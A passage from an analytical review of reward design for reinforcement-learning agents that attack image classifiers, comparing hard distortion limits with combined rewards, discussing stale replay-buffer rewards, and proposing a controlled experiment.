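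They prefer Tchebycheff scalarisation, which measures how far a policy falls short of the best possible value on each goal, multiplies each shortfall by a weight, and minimises the larger result. With weights of 0.4 on success and 0.6 on similarity, leaving images alone scores 0.40, the heavy attack 0.30 and the moderate attack 0.24, so the moderate attack wins with the lowest score. The drawback is that the larger of two totals isn't a sum of step-by-step rewards. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) explains that many learning algorithms assume rewards add up, and that a non-linear rule breaks this assumption.

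Most designers keep the weighted sum and adjust its weights by trial and error. Hayes and colleagues call this process semi-blind, because the designer sees only the policies that a few guesses produce, and doubling a weight needn't double its effect. The process also takes a lot of computation. Ramirez and colleagues describe a network that had to lose half its parameters, where finding an acceptable penalty took seven full training runs. They accept that a penalty may suit a soft preference, but object to using one for a requirement that a model must meet.

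### Old rewards after a change of phase

Teaching the goals in turn creates a problem for a Q-learning agent such as QTRL's, which trains on random samples of past experience from a replay buffer. Each record contains a state, an action, the reward and the next state. When the second phase begins, the reward function changes, but records from the first phase still contain the old rewards.

Ma and Feng's published algorithm uses one buffer for both phases, stores a single total reward in each record, and doesn't clear or recalculate the records when the phase changes. Suppose an action in the first phase left an image with an SSIM of 0.80 and didn't change the victim's confidence. The buffer holds a reward of 0 for that action, but in the second phase the same action would incur the similarity penalty. While half of the records are old, the network learns an estimate that includes only about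 half of the penalty, and the estimate changes as new records replace the old ones.

Freitag and colleagues avoid this by storing the task reward and the behaviour reward separately, so that the agent can recalculate the total with the current weight whenever it samples a record. Emptying the buffer at the switch instead made the average reward more variable but led to a similar final result. Resetting the network's weights disrupted training briefly before the agent recovered. They ran these tests with only two seeds and didn't test a buffer full of outdated rewards, so the size of the effect in QTRL is unknown, though it should be temporary.

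### A limit and a combined reward compared

Domico and colleagues came closest to a controlled test on image attacks. Their two agents have the same states, actions and learning algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which keeps each policy update small. The Max Loss agent has a hard limit of 0.3 on L₂ distortion, and the Min Norm agent has the combined reward instead.

Domico and colleagues trained both agents for 1,200 updates with three random seeds, against three victims on two sets of images, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. Success rose during training in both cases, but by less with the combined reward:

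| Victim | Gain with a hard limit | Gain with a combined reward |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 8.7 points | 5.1 points |
| ResNet-50 | 9.3 points | 5.6 points |
| VGG-16 | 13.2 points | 9.7 points |

They attribute the gap to the Max Loss agent having a built-in distortion limit, while the Min Norm agent has to learn from its reward to keep distortion low.

On images that the agents had never seen, the results were more even. Queries and distortion are averages over successful attacks.

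| Images and victim | Success, limit | Success, combined | Queries, limit | Queries, combined | Distortion, limit | Distortion, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 59% | 62% | 315 | 155 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 64% | 55% | 259 | 103 | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| CIFAR-10, ViT-B/16 | 28% | 17% | 332 | 148 | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| SVHN, ResNet-50 | 45% | 53% | 285 | 249 | 0.30 | 0.36 |
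| SVHN, VGG-16 | 60% | 65% | 255 | 186 | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| SVHN, ViT-B/16 | 32% | 18% | 344 | 192 | 0.30 | 0.18 |

The agent with the combined reward had the higher success rate in three of the six cases and used fewer queries in all of them. But in those three cases it also distorted the images beyond the other agent's limit. The fairest comparison is VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, where the average distortions were almost equal and the combined reward's success rate was nine percentage points lower.

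The agents differed most clearly in distortion. The average was 0.30 every time with a limit, but ranged from 0.12 to 0.42 with a combined reward. It varied this much even though Domico and colleagues had already chosen a separate weight for each set of images, 0.01 for CIFAR-10 and 0.001 for SVHN, whereas the limit did not need to be changed between them.

They also trained Min Norm agents with the weight c set to 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1. Both success and distortion fell as c rose. The paper applies c to the fall in confidence in some places and to the distortion in others, but these results make sense only if c weighted the distortion in the experiments.

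The placement matters because the environment also uses the combined score to decide which actions to keep. If an action wouldn't raise the score, the environment leaves the image unchanged and gives the agent zero reward. The Min Norm agent therefore never receives a negative reward, and a failed attempt only uses up a query. This removes much of the beginner's trap. Both agents also started with some skill. Subtracting the gains from the success rates on the training images suggests that the Min Norm agents began with success rates between about 14% and 55%.

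The rule creates a different obstacle, though, because of the L₂ norm. A full-strength action shifts five pixel values by 0.05 each, a distortion of 0.11. On an untouched image, the whole 0.11 counts against the score. If the distortion is already 0.30, a similar change to five other pixel values raises it by only 0.02. The first action therefore adds the most distortion, and it comes when the victim is most confident and its confidence is hardest to lower. With c at 0.01, the first action must lower the confidence term by more than 0.0011 to be accepted, against 0.0002 for the later action. If the victim is very confident, the rule may reject one first action after another.

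That could explain the poor results against ViT-B/16. The average distortion on CIFAR-10 was 0.12, about what a single full-strength action produces, yet the successful attacks took 148 queries on average. The environment must have rejected most actions, or the agent must have made very small ones. The agent fooled the victim on the few images that needed little change and left the others correctly classified.

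SSIM loss grows with the square of the perturbation when the perturbation is small, so the first action would incur one of the smallest penalties. An agent with an SSIM penalty might therefore get started more easily than the Min Norm agent did, and the weaker learning that Domico and colleagues found may be partly due to their choice of norm.

In their experiment, the agent with the combined reward learned less and produced less predictable distortion, but its training showed no collapse. In an earlier version of the paper, with ten trials per agent, both agents' average return rose during training. PPO may have helped keep training stable, because it makes small updates and learns from fresh experience instead of a buffer of old rewards. A Q-learning agent like QTRL's might be less stable.

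Rare failures could also have gone unnoticed. If one run in ten collapsed, a set of three runs would include no collapses 73% of the time. Even the full set of 18 Min Norm runs in the main experiment, three for each of six victims, would have a 15% chance of including none.

### An experiment that would settle it

QTRL's ablation reports only final scores for agents with and without phases, not how their scores changed during training. An agent whose success rate swung between 20% and 98% before settling could have the same final score as one that improved smoothly. The ablation also uses only one run per class and one set of reward weights, so it can't separate the effect of an unstable reward from that of an unlucky run or a poor choice of weights.

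A better experiment would keep QTRL's victims, actions and learning algorithm and vary only the reward. Some agents would train on the attack reward alone, some on the combined reward from the first episode, and some on the attack reward first and the combined reward later. A fourth group would train on the attack reward under a hard SSIM limit, which the environment could enforce by shrinking any perturbation that violates it. Every agent would get the same number of training queries. The buffer would store the attack and similarity rewards separately, so that outdated rewards couldn't put the two-phase agents at a disadvantage.

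The similarity weight should range from a value at which even an untrained agent gains by attacking to one at which a well-trained agent would stop attacking. Each setting needs about 30 runs, which would give a 96% chance of seeing at least one failure if one run in ten fails. The researchers should record success, SSIM and the share of images left unchanged throughout training. They should also publish every run's curve, because an average can hide a split between runs that succeed and runs in which the agent stops attacking.

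One more group of agents would show whether the combined reward sets a bad goal or a sensible one that is hard to learn from scratch. These agents would begin with the skills of a trained attacker and receive the combined reward immediately. Suppose that, at some weight, they keep attacking while agents that start from scratch stop. The goal is then sensible but can't be reached from scratch, and Ma and Feng are right to teach the attack first. If the skilled agents stop attacking too, the weight is too high, and training in phases won't help. If agents that start from scratch do as well as the two-phase agents at every weight, with no more variation between runs, then adding the goals together doesn't destabilise training in this setting.
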